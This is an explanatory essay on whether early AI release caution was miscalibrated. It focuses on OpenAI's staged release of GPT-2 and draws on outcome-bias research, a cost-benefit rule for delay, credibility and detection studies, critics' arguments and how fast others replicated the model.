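# Was early caution about releasing AI models miscalibrated? GPT-2, LaMDA and the election disinformation forecasts

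## What would it mean for release caution to be miscalibrated?

Release caution is the practice of delaying, limiting or refusing public access to an AI model because of what its release might lead to. Arguments about whether it has been excessive usually return to three episodes, which critics now often cite as proof that worry about AI is overblown. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but published only a much smaller version, citing fears of malicious use. Google later built a chatbot, LaMDA, and kept it from the public. Many experts also predicted that AI would flood elections with disinformation, but this was a forecast and involved no decision to hold back a particular model.

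Forecasts are calibrated when they match the evidence available at the time, so that harms given a 10% chance occur about one time in ten. This standard is harder to apply to caution, because a decision to hold back a model combines a probability, which developers rarely state, with a judgment about how bad the harm would be and what would be lost by waiting. Developers can therefore misjudge how cautious to be by forecasting badly or by weighing the stakes badly.

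### How developers release models

A language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce more text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 simply to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced the model. A model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its maker, retrain it for new purposes and remove its safeguards.

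The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the options for release on a scale. At one end, nobody outside the developer can use the model. Further along, the public can use it through a single app, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Further still, anyone can download the weights, and at the far end the developer also publishes the training data and code.

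API access lets a developer watch for abuse and cut off abusers. In a comment to a US government agency on open model weights, OpenAI described disrupting threat actors who had used its models to help with cyber operations. It argued that it could not have done so if those actors had been running the weights on their own hardware. Published weights also cannot be recalled, whereas a developer who waits can still release later. Hosting sites can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else saved.

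Staged release is a compromise between releasing a model all at once and withholding it. OpenAI used the term for publishing a family of models gradually, from weaker to stronger, and watching for harm at each step. Bengio and colleagues use it for opening a model to progressively larger groups. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the pauses between stages are for monitoring malicious actors and researching possible harms, which can take weeks to years. The method depends on the developer keeping control of the later stages. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

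Iterative deployment is OpenAI's policy of releasing successive models and learning about safety from their use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* links the policy to a change in how the company expects AI to develop. OpenAI once expected a sudden jump to world-changing systems, so it thought developers had to practise early by treating existing models with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It says its handling of GPT-2 reflected that older view. It now expects continuous progress and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

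A developer might withhold a model to make a particular harm less likely or less severe, or to establish a practice that later, more dangerous models will need. Caution that looks excessive as harm prevention might still make sense as norm-setting. A count of the harms that followed is mainly evidence about whether the caution was justified as harm prevention.

### Three claims inside "overblown"

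Someone who calls a past warning overblown may mean that the harm did not occur, that it was never likely, or that the downsides of caution outweighed its benefits. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

Whether a harm occurred is a question about the historical record, but the answer can still be uncertain. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on the frequency and severity of harms remain limited for most AI risks. A lack of reports is weaker evidence that no harm occurred than a search that found none.

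How likely a harm was should be judged by the odds at the time of the decision, because harms with a one-in-fifty chance usually don't happen and harms with a one-in-a-thousand chance occasionally do. Whether caution was justified depends on more than those odds. Delaying a release can be justified even if the harm is improbable, provided the harm would be very large and the delay has few drawbacks. But a delay may not be justified even when harm is probable if other groups are about to publish an equivalent model, because it would then prevent almost none of the harm.

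An ex ante judgment assesses a decision by what people knew when they made it, while an ex post judgment assesses it by what happened afterwards. The claim that no harm occurred is ex post. The claims about the likelihood of harm and the drawbacks of caution are ex ante, so critics who support them only by pointing to the absence of harm afterwards still need to show that they were justified by what people knew at the time.

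### Why people judge decisions by results

Psychologists have measured how readily people judge a decision by its outcome. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments in which volunteers learned about decisions, the odds the decision maker had faced and how things turned out, then judged the decisions. Since the volunteers already knew everything relevant that the decision maker had known, the outcome should have made no difference to their judgments.

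Knowing the outcome changed how people rated decisions. In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated decisions in 15 medical cases on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation could relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician's decision to go ahead received a mean rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the decision turned out well. The researchers asked the last eight participants whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the same bias.

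In a second experiment, with 41 participants, Baron and Hershey tested whether a death draws people's attention to the arguments against operating, as they suspected. They asked participants to rate the importance of each argument. The ratings shifted as expected for surgery that a physician had chosen but did not clearly shift for the other decisions, so attention explains at most part of the effect.

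The third experiment comes closest to release caution, because it included people who turned down a risk. Forty participants judged choices between money gambles. In one, a man could take a certain $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the certain $200, they rated the choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and at 9.3 if it would have won. He got less credit for the same safe choice, at the same odds, when the risk he avoided would not have hurt him. A developer who holds back a model that later proves harmless is in much the same position.

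Volunteers might have thought that a death reflected on the physician's surgical skill, so in their fourth experiment Baron and Hershey told 29 participants that someone else performed the operation. They also excluded the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes should count. The bias was smaller but still present, and it extended to predictions of the physician's future competence.

In the fifth experiment, each of 111 students saw only one result. In a hypothetical game, a fellow student drew for both of them from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary deck. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let that person choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The person who lost had reasoned better, because drawing a losing card from an unknown deck is a reason to switch, while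 drawing a winning card is a reason to stay.

These samples were small and consisted largely of students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. The mean rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Among the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was smaller but remained, at 1.71 against 0.96. Most of the others thought that outcomes *should* count, so for many people this is a considered view rather than a slip. The experiments, which concern surgery and small bets, show how common the error is but not whether any given critic of GPT-2 made it.

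Hindsight also distorts judgments about past caution. In experiments published in 1975, Fischhoff found that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how probable that outcome looked beforehand. People who know that a feared harm did not occur will tend to feel that this was always obvious.

Baron and Hershey name two situations in which outcomes are still legitimate evidence. Someone who does not know what the decision maker knew can treat a bad result as a hint of bad reasoning. People can also learn from a result about the odds in similar cases, as they learn about an unknown deck by drawing cards from it. Years of harmless use of one model are a fair reason to worry less about the next model of similar ability, but much weaker evidence that the original worry was unreasonable.

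### A rule for holding back

An ex ante verdict needs a standard, and the simplest compares expected benefit with cost. A developer should hold a model back when

p × H × r > C

Here p is the chance that immediate release leads to serious misuse, H is the size of the harm if it does, r is the share of that harm that delay averts, and C is the loss caused by delay, in the same units as H. C includes research that outsiders cannot do and benefits that users go without. H should cover only the harm that the release adds. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

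The rule adapts one from weather forecasting. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, consider a precaution that costs one tenth of the loss a storm would cause, and advise taking it whenever the chance of the storm exceeds one tenth. Their threshold is the cost divided by the loss. The rule for AI also needs the factor r, because holding a model back seldom removes the whole danger.

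Suppose, for illustration, that p is 2%, H is 1,000, r is 0.25 and C is 3. The expected benefit of delay is 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.25 = 5, which is more than 3, so delay is right. Yet immediate release would have caused no harm 98 times in 100, so a developer who correctly chose to delay would nearly always look overcautious afterwards.

Someone can judge the danger correctly and still be wrong about whether to delay release, because the verdict also depends on quantities that public argument tends to leave out. With H, r and C as above, delay is worthwhile whenever p exceeds 1.2%. If r falls to 0.1, perhaps because rivals can soon copy the model, the benefit drops to 2 and delay becomes a mistake, even though the danger is unchanged.

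*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the expected harm from misuse by multiplying the yearly number of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. It does this for each route of attack, subtracts the harm that would happen without AI, and adds up the results. A tiny chance of success per attempt can still matter. For example, 10,000 attempts a year with a one-in-a-million chance each yield an expected 0.01 successes a year. The paper then multiplies the total by a factor that depends on the method of release. The factor is 1 for public API access and less than 1 for restricted access, and it can be more than 1 for open weights because people can copy and alter them. Developers therefore have more options than releasing a model or withholding it, and it often makes sense to compare neighbouring levels of access.

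*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) also models the length of the delay. The direct loss from delay grows in proportion to its length, and some harm accumulates even before release. Delay helps partly by letting selected defenders, such as people who protect computer systems, use the new capability first. The chance that they finish deploying it within a window of length τ is 1 − e^(−μτ), where μ is the rate at which they work. If μ is 2 per year, they have a 63% chance of finishing within six months and an 86% chance within a year. Doubling the delay from six months to a year therefore doubles the direct loss but adds only 23 percentage points to the defenders' chance of finishing. On these assumptions a short delay is much easier to justify than a long one, so a critic can reasonably agree with a developer's decision to pause but object to the length of the pause.

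### How much a quiet outcome proves

Suppose a developer puts the chance of serious misuse at 2%, a critic puts it at 0.2%, and no serious misuse occurs. That outcome had a probability of 99.8% under the critic's forecast and 98% under the developer's, so it favors the critic's by a factor of 1.02. An observer who began evenly split between the two forecasts should now give the critic's a probability of 50.5%.

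The same calculation gives a very different result for bolder forecasts. If one person had said 80% and another 20%, a quiet outcome favours the lower forecast by a factor of 4, and the evenly split observer moves to 80% confidence in that forecast.

| Forecasts compared | Chance of a quiet outcome under each | Factor by which quiet favours the lower forecast | Factor by which harm favours the higher forecast |
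|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 0.2% | 98% and 99.8% | 1.02 | 10 |
| 10% and 1% | 90% and 99% | 1.1 | 10 |
| 50% and 5% | 50% and 95% | 1.9 | 10 |
| 80% and 20% | 20% and 80% | 4 | 4 |

A single case can refute a confident forecast but is only weak evidence against a hedged one. With the invented numbers used earlier, delay is right if the chance of harm is 2% and wrong if it is 0.2%, where the expected benefit of delay is only 0.5 and its downside is 3. The dispute over whether to hold back is about which of those forecasts is closer to the truth, and a quiet release is almost equally likely under both. It would take about 127 independent quiet releases to favour the lower forecast by a factor of ten, far more than the three famous episodes provide.

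In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a short story on an online forum, a boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come running, find no wolf and call him an alarmist. If his estimate is exactly right, two such warnings in a row will both pass without a wolf about 90% of the time.

Critics can fairly reply that if no single result can count against a hedged warning, a person can keep issuing such warnings without ever having to admit a mistake. A warning that something "could" happen, with no probability attached, is worse because nobody can score it at all. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 was of this kind. The company listed possible misuses without giving odds and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Such hedging protects a forecaster from being refuted but doesn't make the forecast right. Testing a forecast with a low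 or unstated probability takes other evidence, such as whether malicious users tried the model, whether its output was useful to them, and what they could already do without it.

Forecasters who spoke confidently should be judged more strictly. If a wave of election disinformation failed to appear, that would count much more against someone who called it nearly certain than against someone who called it a serious possibility. Grouping them together as "the experts" hides this difference.

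### Prevented harms and missed ones

The arithmetic so far leaves out the effect of the caution itself, which was meant to change the outcome. Suppose that the forecasts of 80% and 20% are for harm after immediate release, and that delay cuts the chance of harm by nine tenths. The chances after a delay are then 8% and 2%, so an outcome without harm favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.07. When caution works, it therefore removes most of the evidence about whether it was necessary. The same problem affects public warnings, which may prompt other people to prepare.

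Defenders of caution cannot count every quiet year as a success, because a quiet year is equally consistent with the delay having prevented nothing. To show that delay prevented harm, they need separate evidence, such as evidence that people wanted the model for harmful ends and could find no substitute, or that defences built during the delay later worked. A later full release also helps, because observers can then see what happens without the restriction.

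Miscalibration includes misses, which are harms that came without a warning, as well as false alarms, which are warnings that weren't followed by harm. The same organisation can produce both at once. After two years of offering its models through an API, OpenAI reported that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". Counting only one kind of error will therefore give a skewed view of whether there was too much caution or too little.

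Even a full tally has to weight the two errors, because they rarely do equal harm. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10, and a town uses it whenever the forecast chance of the loss is 20%. Over time, the town will see four false alarms for every real event. It will have spent 5 to save 10, despite being wrong 80% of the time. In a 2025 study of hazard warnings, Stephenson derives the expected loss from how common the event is, the ratio of cost to loss, and how often the warnings catch a real event, so a count of false alarms alone isn't enough to grade a warning system.

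Besides wasting precautions, false alarms can use up the trust that later warnings need. According to *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note on public warnings, one false alarm usually does not reduce the response to the next warning if the public understands why it happened, but warnings about hazards with a high ratio of false alarms become less effective over time at prompting people to act. If AI warnings work the same way, holding back a harmless model can make it harder for whoever later has to warn about a dangerous one, and how much harder depends on how well the first developer explained the decision.

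## What did OpenAI do with GPT-2, and what did it fear?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 with a blog post, a technical paper and samples of the model's writing. The model has 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI also trained it on more than ten times as much text, taken from 8 million web pages. To keep out low-quality pages, OpenAI used only those linked in Reddit posts that had earned at least three points from other users.

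The method was not new. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT, but the extra size improved the results by a surprising amount. In the LAMBADA test, a model must predict the last word of a passage and usually needs the whole passage to do it. Researchers score the test by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. People score about 1 or 2, the previous best system scored 99, and GPT-2 scored 8.6. Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, recalled searching the output of an earlier dialogue system in late 2016 for a single plausible-sounding sentence. Lowe, a doctoral student who had once interned at OpenAI, thought that colleagues shown GPT-2's best story a day before the announcement would not have believed that a machine wrote it.

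On topics that came up often in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample about half the time. It did badly on technical subjects. It also repeated itself, changed topic abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

### What OpenAI feared

OpenAI published the paper, the code for generating text and a model about a twelfth the size of the full one. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. In the post, it named four malicious uses it could imagine: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing.

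People were already doing all of these things without GPT-2. OpenAI was concerned that language models, like recent tools for faking images, audio and video, would make them cheaper. It also expected that users could steer the output by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts to pick up their style and content. OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then generate reviews with a chosen star rating.

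Datanami (2019) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, as saying that the technology could be used for disinformation or propaganda if it matured, which might take "one or two years". Clark also compared it to the face-swapping software behind deepfakes. According to The Lowdown Blog (2019), developers had released that software openly, and people soon used it to make pornography of others without their consent. Miles Brundage, who also worked on policy at OpenAI, stressed in the same coverage that releasing the full model would be irreversible.

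OpenAI called its decision an "experiment", admitted that it was unsure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It claimed only that its strategy would limit who could do so at first and give the AI community more time to discuss the implications. In the terms of the rule for holding back, OpenAI was conceding that r, the share of the harm that delay averts, might be small, though it didn't know how small. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own account of the episode, that before the announcement the company had been unsure whether other labs would publish similar systems, or how soon.

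In the post, OpenAI justified its decision both as a way to prevent harm and as a way to help set publication norms. The four misuses belong to the first reason. On the second, OpenAI wrote that AI researchers would eventually have to settle such norms, as biotechnology and computer security researchers had tried to do, and offered its decision as a case study. It did not say how much weight each reason carried, which later made it hard to agree on what would count as success.

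### How the press arrived at "too dangerous to release"

The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's post. The Next Web traced the coverage to an email that OpenAI sent to selected journalists under embargo. OpenAI also let some of them try the full model. The Guardian printed a fake news article that GPT-2 had generated in 15 seconds, and other outlets then picked up the story.

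Press coverage quickly made OpenAI's wording stronger. On 15 February the Independent published Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, which attributed the phrase to OpenAI in its headline but quoted the company's milder wording further down. Gizmodo reported in its headline that a company backed by Elon Musk claimed to have built a text generator "too dangerous to release", and WIRED ran *The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public*. TechCrunch was also using the phrase by 17 February, as Bailey recorded in *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good*. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called one such headline "overwrought", but also thought GPT-2 could write astoundingly humanlike text.

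OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the trained model because of concerns about malicious use, and headlines shortened this, naturally if carelessly, to "too dangerous to release." The shorter version left out OpenAI's doubt, which matters because a lack of harm afterward counts much less against a hedged warning than against a confident one. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they hadn't known GPT-2 to be dangerous but weren't sure it was safe, and that their concern was with text generators in general. The Next Web still partly blamed OpenAI for the coverage, because the company's email had combined news of one model with an argument about how to release AI models in general.

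### Four stages in nine months

In February OpenAI gave no date for releasing the full model and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It announced a staged release in May, when it published the second version. The report by Solaiman and colleagues presents all nine months as one staged process, although OpenAI had not announced such a process in February.

| 2019 | Version released | Share of full size | What OpenAI published with it |
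|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector and an updated report |

OpenAI's early posts give the sizes of the first two versions as 117 million and 345 million, but the models are the same.

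OpenAI's reasons for going ahead changed with each version it released. In May, it judged that the second version carried much less risk than the full model and that many groups could already train something similar. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. By November, other developers had released larger models, so there was little reason to withhold the full model. OpenAI said it had still kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete example of a staged release to learn from.

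Between stages, OpenAI shared the larger versions with four research partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well statistical methods could detect its output after fine-tuning.

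Partners received the model itself, under a non-commercial legal agreement, or a secure interface for generating text. The standard agreement barred them from passing the model to anyone else and required a progress report every four weeks. They also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without its written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. These terms reduced the chance of a leak, but the main outside evidence about GPT-2 therefore came from researchers whose work OpenAI could block. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that the arrangement was also hard to scale, because OpenAI had to negotiate each agreement separately and every additional partner made a leak more likely.

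### Did people believe GPT-2's text?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain, a researcher at the group Politiwatch, ran the studies of credibility. In their early work, they gave GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article, generated 20 continuations with each version of the model and picked the three or four most readable by hand, much as a propagandist might. In one group of readers, 72% judged the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles. In August, in the post releasing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI reported that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

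The 72% figure reflects GPT-2's performance with human selection. The quality of unselected text matters more for spam or mass disinformation, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study without that step. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar text. The researchers recruited about 200 people per version through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, and each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10.

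| Version | Mean credibility (1 to 10) | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The gap between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, although 19 readers gave the full model a perfect score, against 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. Some of the stories were plainly absurd, including one that described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several readers complained of fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written the story. Kreps and McCain found that readers often noticed errors and then explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

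OpenAI took the small final gain as a reason to release the full model. That is a reasonable argument about marginal risk, since anyone could already download the 774-million-parameter version, but it depends on that earlier release. A developer who always compares the next version with the last one can reach a much more capable model without ever taking a step that looks large. The study was also narrow. Every story started from the same sentence about the same event, and every participant read a synthetic story, so there is no score for human writing to compare with the 6.91. It also did not test whether the stories changed anyone's opinions.

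### Could extremists use it?

The Middlebury researchers, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, asked whether an extremist group could turn GPT-2 into a source of propaganda. They collected texts from four ideologies: manifestos by white supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writings and Marxist-Leninist works. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each collection, then prompted each copy to name the greatest danger facing the world. They fed the last sentence of its answer back in as a new prompt, did this three times and joined the results, which gave them about 50 longer texts per ideology.

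Scoring a text's ideology directly is difficult, so the researchers measured its vocabulary and used software to sort the texts by topic. The copies quickly picked up the distinctive terms of their sources, and the texts fell into clear groups by ideology. In one lapse, the white supremacist copy produced a passage attacking Christianity, apparently because one manifesto had set out that view to rebut it.

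The study established that the misuse was technically possible with a modest collection of texts, but not that the propaganda would recruit anyone or that extremists were short of propaganda. A survey to test whether experts and ordinary readers could tell the synthetic texts from real ones was still only planned.

### Why 95% detection was too low

If software could reliably recognise GPT-2's text, platforms could filter it out and release would be less risky. OpenAI's simplest detector, which looked at the frequency of words and word pairs, was 88% accurate at distinguishing the smallest model's text from human writing, but only 74% accurate with the full model's text. Guessing would have been right half the time. A stronger detector, which OpenAI built by fine-tuning another language model, RoBERTa, was about 95% accurate with the full model's text.

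OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate, because most text online comes from people. Suppose a platform checks a million posts, of which 1% are synthetic, with a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about 84% of the posts it flags will be human. At 99.9% accuracy, it will flag 990 human posts, about 9% of all the posts it flags.

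Even the 95% figure was favourable, because the test texts were several hundred words long and detection was less reliable on short ones, such as typical social media posts. Fine-tuning the generator also made its output harder to detect. The detector from Grover, a rival model, missed most of the Middlebury team's extremist texts. But it almost never mistook human writing for synthetic text, so the researchers argued that if it flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a network of accounts, investigators would have good reason to look closer. OpenAI similarly concluded that platforms should combine detectors with human judgment and with data they already used against human trolls, such as when accounts post and how they connect to each other.

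### The search for misuse

OpenAI also looked for people misusing the versions it had released. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential abusers into three groups by skill: amateurs, programmers able to build a tool such as a spam bot, and well-funded organisations such as state agencies. They monitored forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who showed little technical understanding. The talk had died down by the middle of May. They attributed it to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning had helped spread the idea of misusing the model.

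In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no sign that anyone was writing the code to do so. Because OpenAI had searched for misuse, this is better evidence than a lack of reports, at least about amateurs and programmers who discuss their plans in public. It is weak evidence about states, which don't discuss theirs in public, and Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. OpenAI also searched before the public had the full model, so the search could not show how people would use that version.

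### The criticism in 2019

Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. The machine-learning researcher Matt Gardner complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the full model before any outside researcher Gardner knew of, and accused OpenAI of having "intentionally" created the uproar. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop having babies. OpenAI depended on donations at the time, had courted reporters and stood to gain from stories about dangerous AI. Lowe conceded that outsiders could not rule out publicity as a motive, but argued that OpenAI's questions about misuse would deserve an answer even if its motives were bad.

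Motive is hard to test, and other critics challenged OpenAI's reasoning instead. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, made the fullest case in an open letter published there, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that society has to restrict access to bombs because knowing about them doesn't protect anyone, whereas knowing about photo editing protects people by making them stop trusting photographs. Stalin could erase rivals from pictures when few people knew this was possible, but decades of Photoshop have done little damage. On this view, the best defence against synthetic text is to make everyone familiar with it, and withholding the model makes that harder.

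Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous. OpenAI's showcase sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, reportedly took ten attempts to produce, and it gives the animals one horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang later added a correction saying that the letter had linked to the wrong unselected samples and that the right ones were much closer in quality to the showcase. The letter allowed for a short delay in releasing some deceptive technologies and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date.

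Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in the same magazine, The Gradient, with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. Zelikman was less worried about long fake articles than about astroturfing, or faked grassroots support. When someone flooded a US regulator with bogus comments against net neutrality, the near-identical wording exposed the campaign. GPT-2 could word every comment differently, and a two-sentence comment leaves little room for mistakes such as giving a unicorn extra horns. Zelikman also argued that Photoshop was a poor comparison because people use pictures mainly to support what they say in words. If people had to distrust written text as well, websites might have to verify every user's identity, and people could lose the ability to speak anonymously.

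Zhang and Zelikman disagreed mainly about whether public scepticism is an easy defence. Zhang's history of photography suggests that people do adapt, but they could also check a photograph against other sources. Zelikman argues more convincingly about the kind of harm than about what withholding the model could achieve. Zelikman expected someone to publish an equivalent model within months, and admitted that the governments and corporations with the most to gain could build their own. The remaining reason for withholding it was to set a norm by practising such decisions on a model whose release would not be catastrophic.

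Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that training an equivalent model would take a month and about $50,000 of rented computing, or perhaps double that with trial and error. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford this, but many of the small groups that might build defences could not. Still, a couple of months' warning would help people prepare. Howard could not decide in that post whether OpenAI should release the model, but within days he told Axios, for *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), that the company had done the right thing and communicated it poorly.

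The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, did not say whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but it criticized how OpenAI had done so. OpenAI had listed possible harms without rigorously assessing any of them, and by keeping the model from researchers it had prevented others from assessing them. The EFF also rejected the term "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, it means that a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker and keeps quiet until the maker has fixed it. No company could issue a fix for convincing fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

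Experts outside OpenAI also disagreed about how large the risk was. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, pointed out in CNN's *This AI is so good at writing that its creators won't let you use it* that similar models were already public and that paying people in poor countries to write fake reviews was cheap. His objection bears directly on OpenAI's fear, which was about cost. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought OpenAI's decision was sensible because a convincing text generator, combined with software for making realistic faces, could fill social networks with fake people. Neither had measured the costs, and OpenAI had not published an estimate.

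Critics also complained that OpenAI had betrayed scientific openness. AI researchers usually published their models, and Google had released its language model BERT in full only months before. According to Axios, OpenAI was the first major AI research organisation known to have kept work secret for safety reasons. VentureBeat noted that outsiders could not fully verify OpenAI's results, and Lawfare reported that some suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI". The EFF feared that private labs, which already had commercial reasons for secrecy, would now have a respectable excuse for it. Sam Bowman of New York University thought the compromise slowed research without making anyone safer in the long run.

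OpenAI made some changes in response to these criticisms, but it also defended its approach. In May it announced partnerships that gave a few academics the access the EFF had wanted for researchers in general. The studies that followed supplied some of the missing evidence, but only after OpenAI had made the decision they were meant to inform. Dario Amodei, then one of OpenAI's research leaders, defended the caution by pointing to social media, whose designers had not considered what their products might do to democracy.

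The argument continued through the later stages. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen, who had helped to build a replica of GPT-2, said that withholding the model mainly slowed work on countermeasures, since such models were the best tools for spotting their own output. OpenAI's experiments only partly support this. RoBERTa, which was already public, made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of the same size. But training a detector takes many examples of synthetic text. OpenAI had published hundreds of unselected samples in February, but it did not release a large collection, with about 250,000 samples for each version and setting, until May.

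Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, which had also released Grover in stages, applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark replied that AI researchers would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes work, and that OpenAI had set out to create one because none existed.

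## Did holding back GPT-2 prevent any harm?

In his reply, Clark defended the decision as a precedent. The evidence suggests that the delay itself prevented little harm, judging by how long it kept GPT-2 from people who would have abused it and what they could have done with the model.

### How long did the delay last?

OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months, but the public waited only about six months for a close substitute. When OpenAI reported more than five replications in August 2019, nobody had yet released a full-size model, partly because other developers had chosen not to publish. Later that month, a team at Brown University released the weights of OpenGPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter copy.

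Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that two master's students with no experience of language modelling could replicate many of OpenAI's results. The team adapted Grover's published code and kept most of its settings. Like OpenAI, they gathered training data from pages linked on Reddit. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned its data and did not answer their questions, so they devised their own filters. Their model still predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard tests. Training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided the computing through a research programme.

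Some replications were less successful. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also built a copy and planned to publish it, but decided not to after talking to other researchers. In *Addendum*, a note on the results, Leahy admitted letting test material mix with the training data and not knowing all the details of OpenAI's method. A count of replications may therefore overstate how many groups had a model as good as GPT-2.

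Better-funded developers soon trained much larger models than GPT-2. By August, NVIDIA had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many.

The delay therefore affected people very differently. Someone who could only download a finished model had to wait until August for a full-size one, but could use the 355-million-parameter version from May. A government or a large company did not have to wait for OpenAI. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer workable once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released a smaller version, because motivated people could replicate the rest.

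### What falling costs did to the delay

Jack Clark, who had since moved to the AI company Anthropic, looked back on the episode in the newsletter *Import AI 375* in June 2024. He cited a public estimate that GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and calculated that it would cost about $250 in 2024. He called this napkin math and doubled both figures to be safe, which leaves the ratio at 200 to 1. If the price fell steadily, it halved about every eight months and would have dropped to about $23,000 during the nine-month delay.

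An even lower figure, $20, also circulates. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes training a GPT-2 model for that price, but it was the smallest version, which OpenAI never withheld.

Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in half a decade. This is a strong argument against trying to restrict a model of fixed ability for years, but a weaker one against a pause of several months. OpenAI had claimed only that its delay would gain some time.

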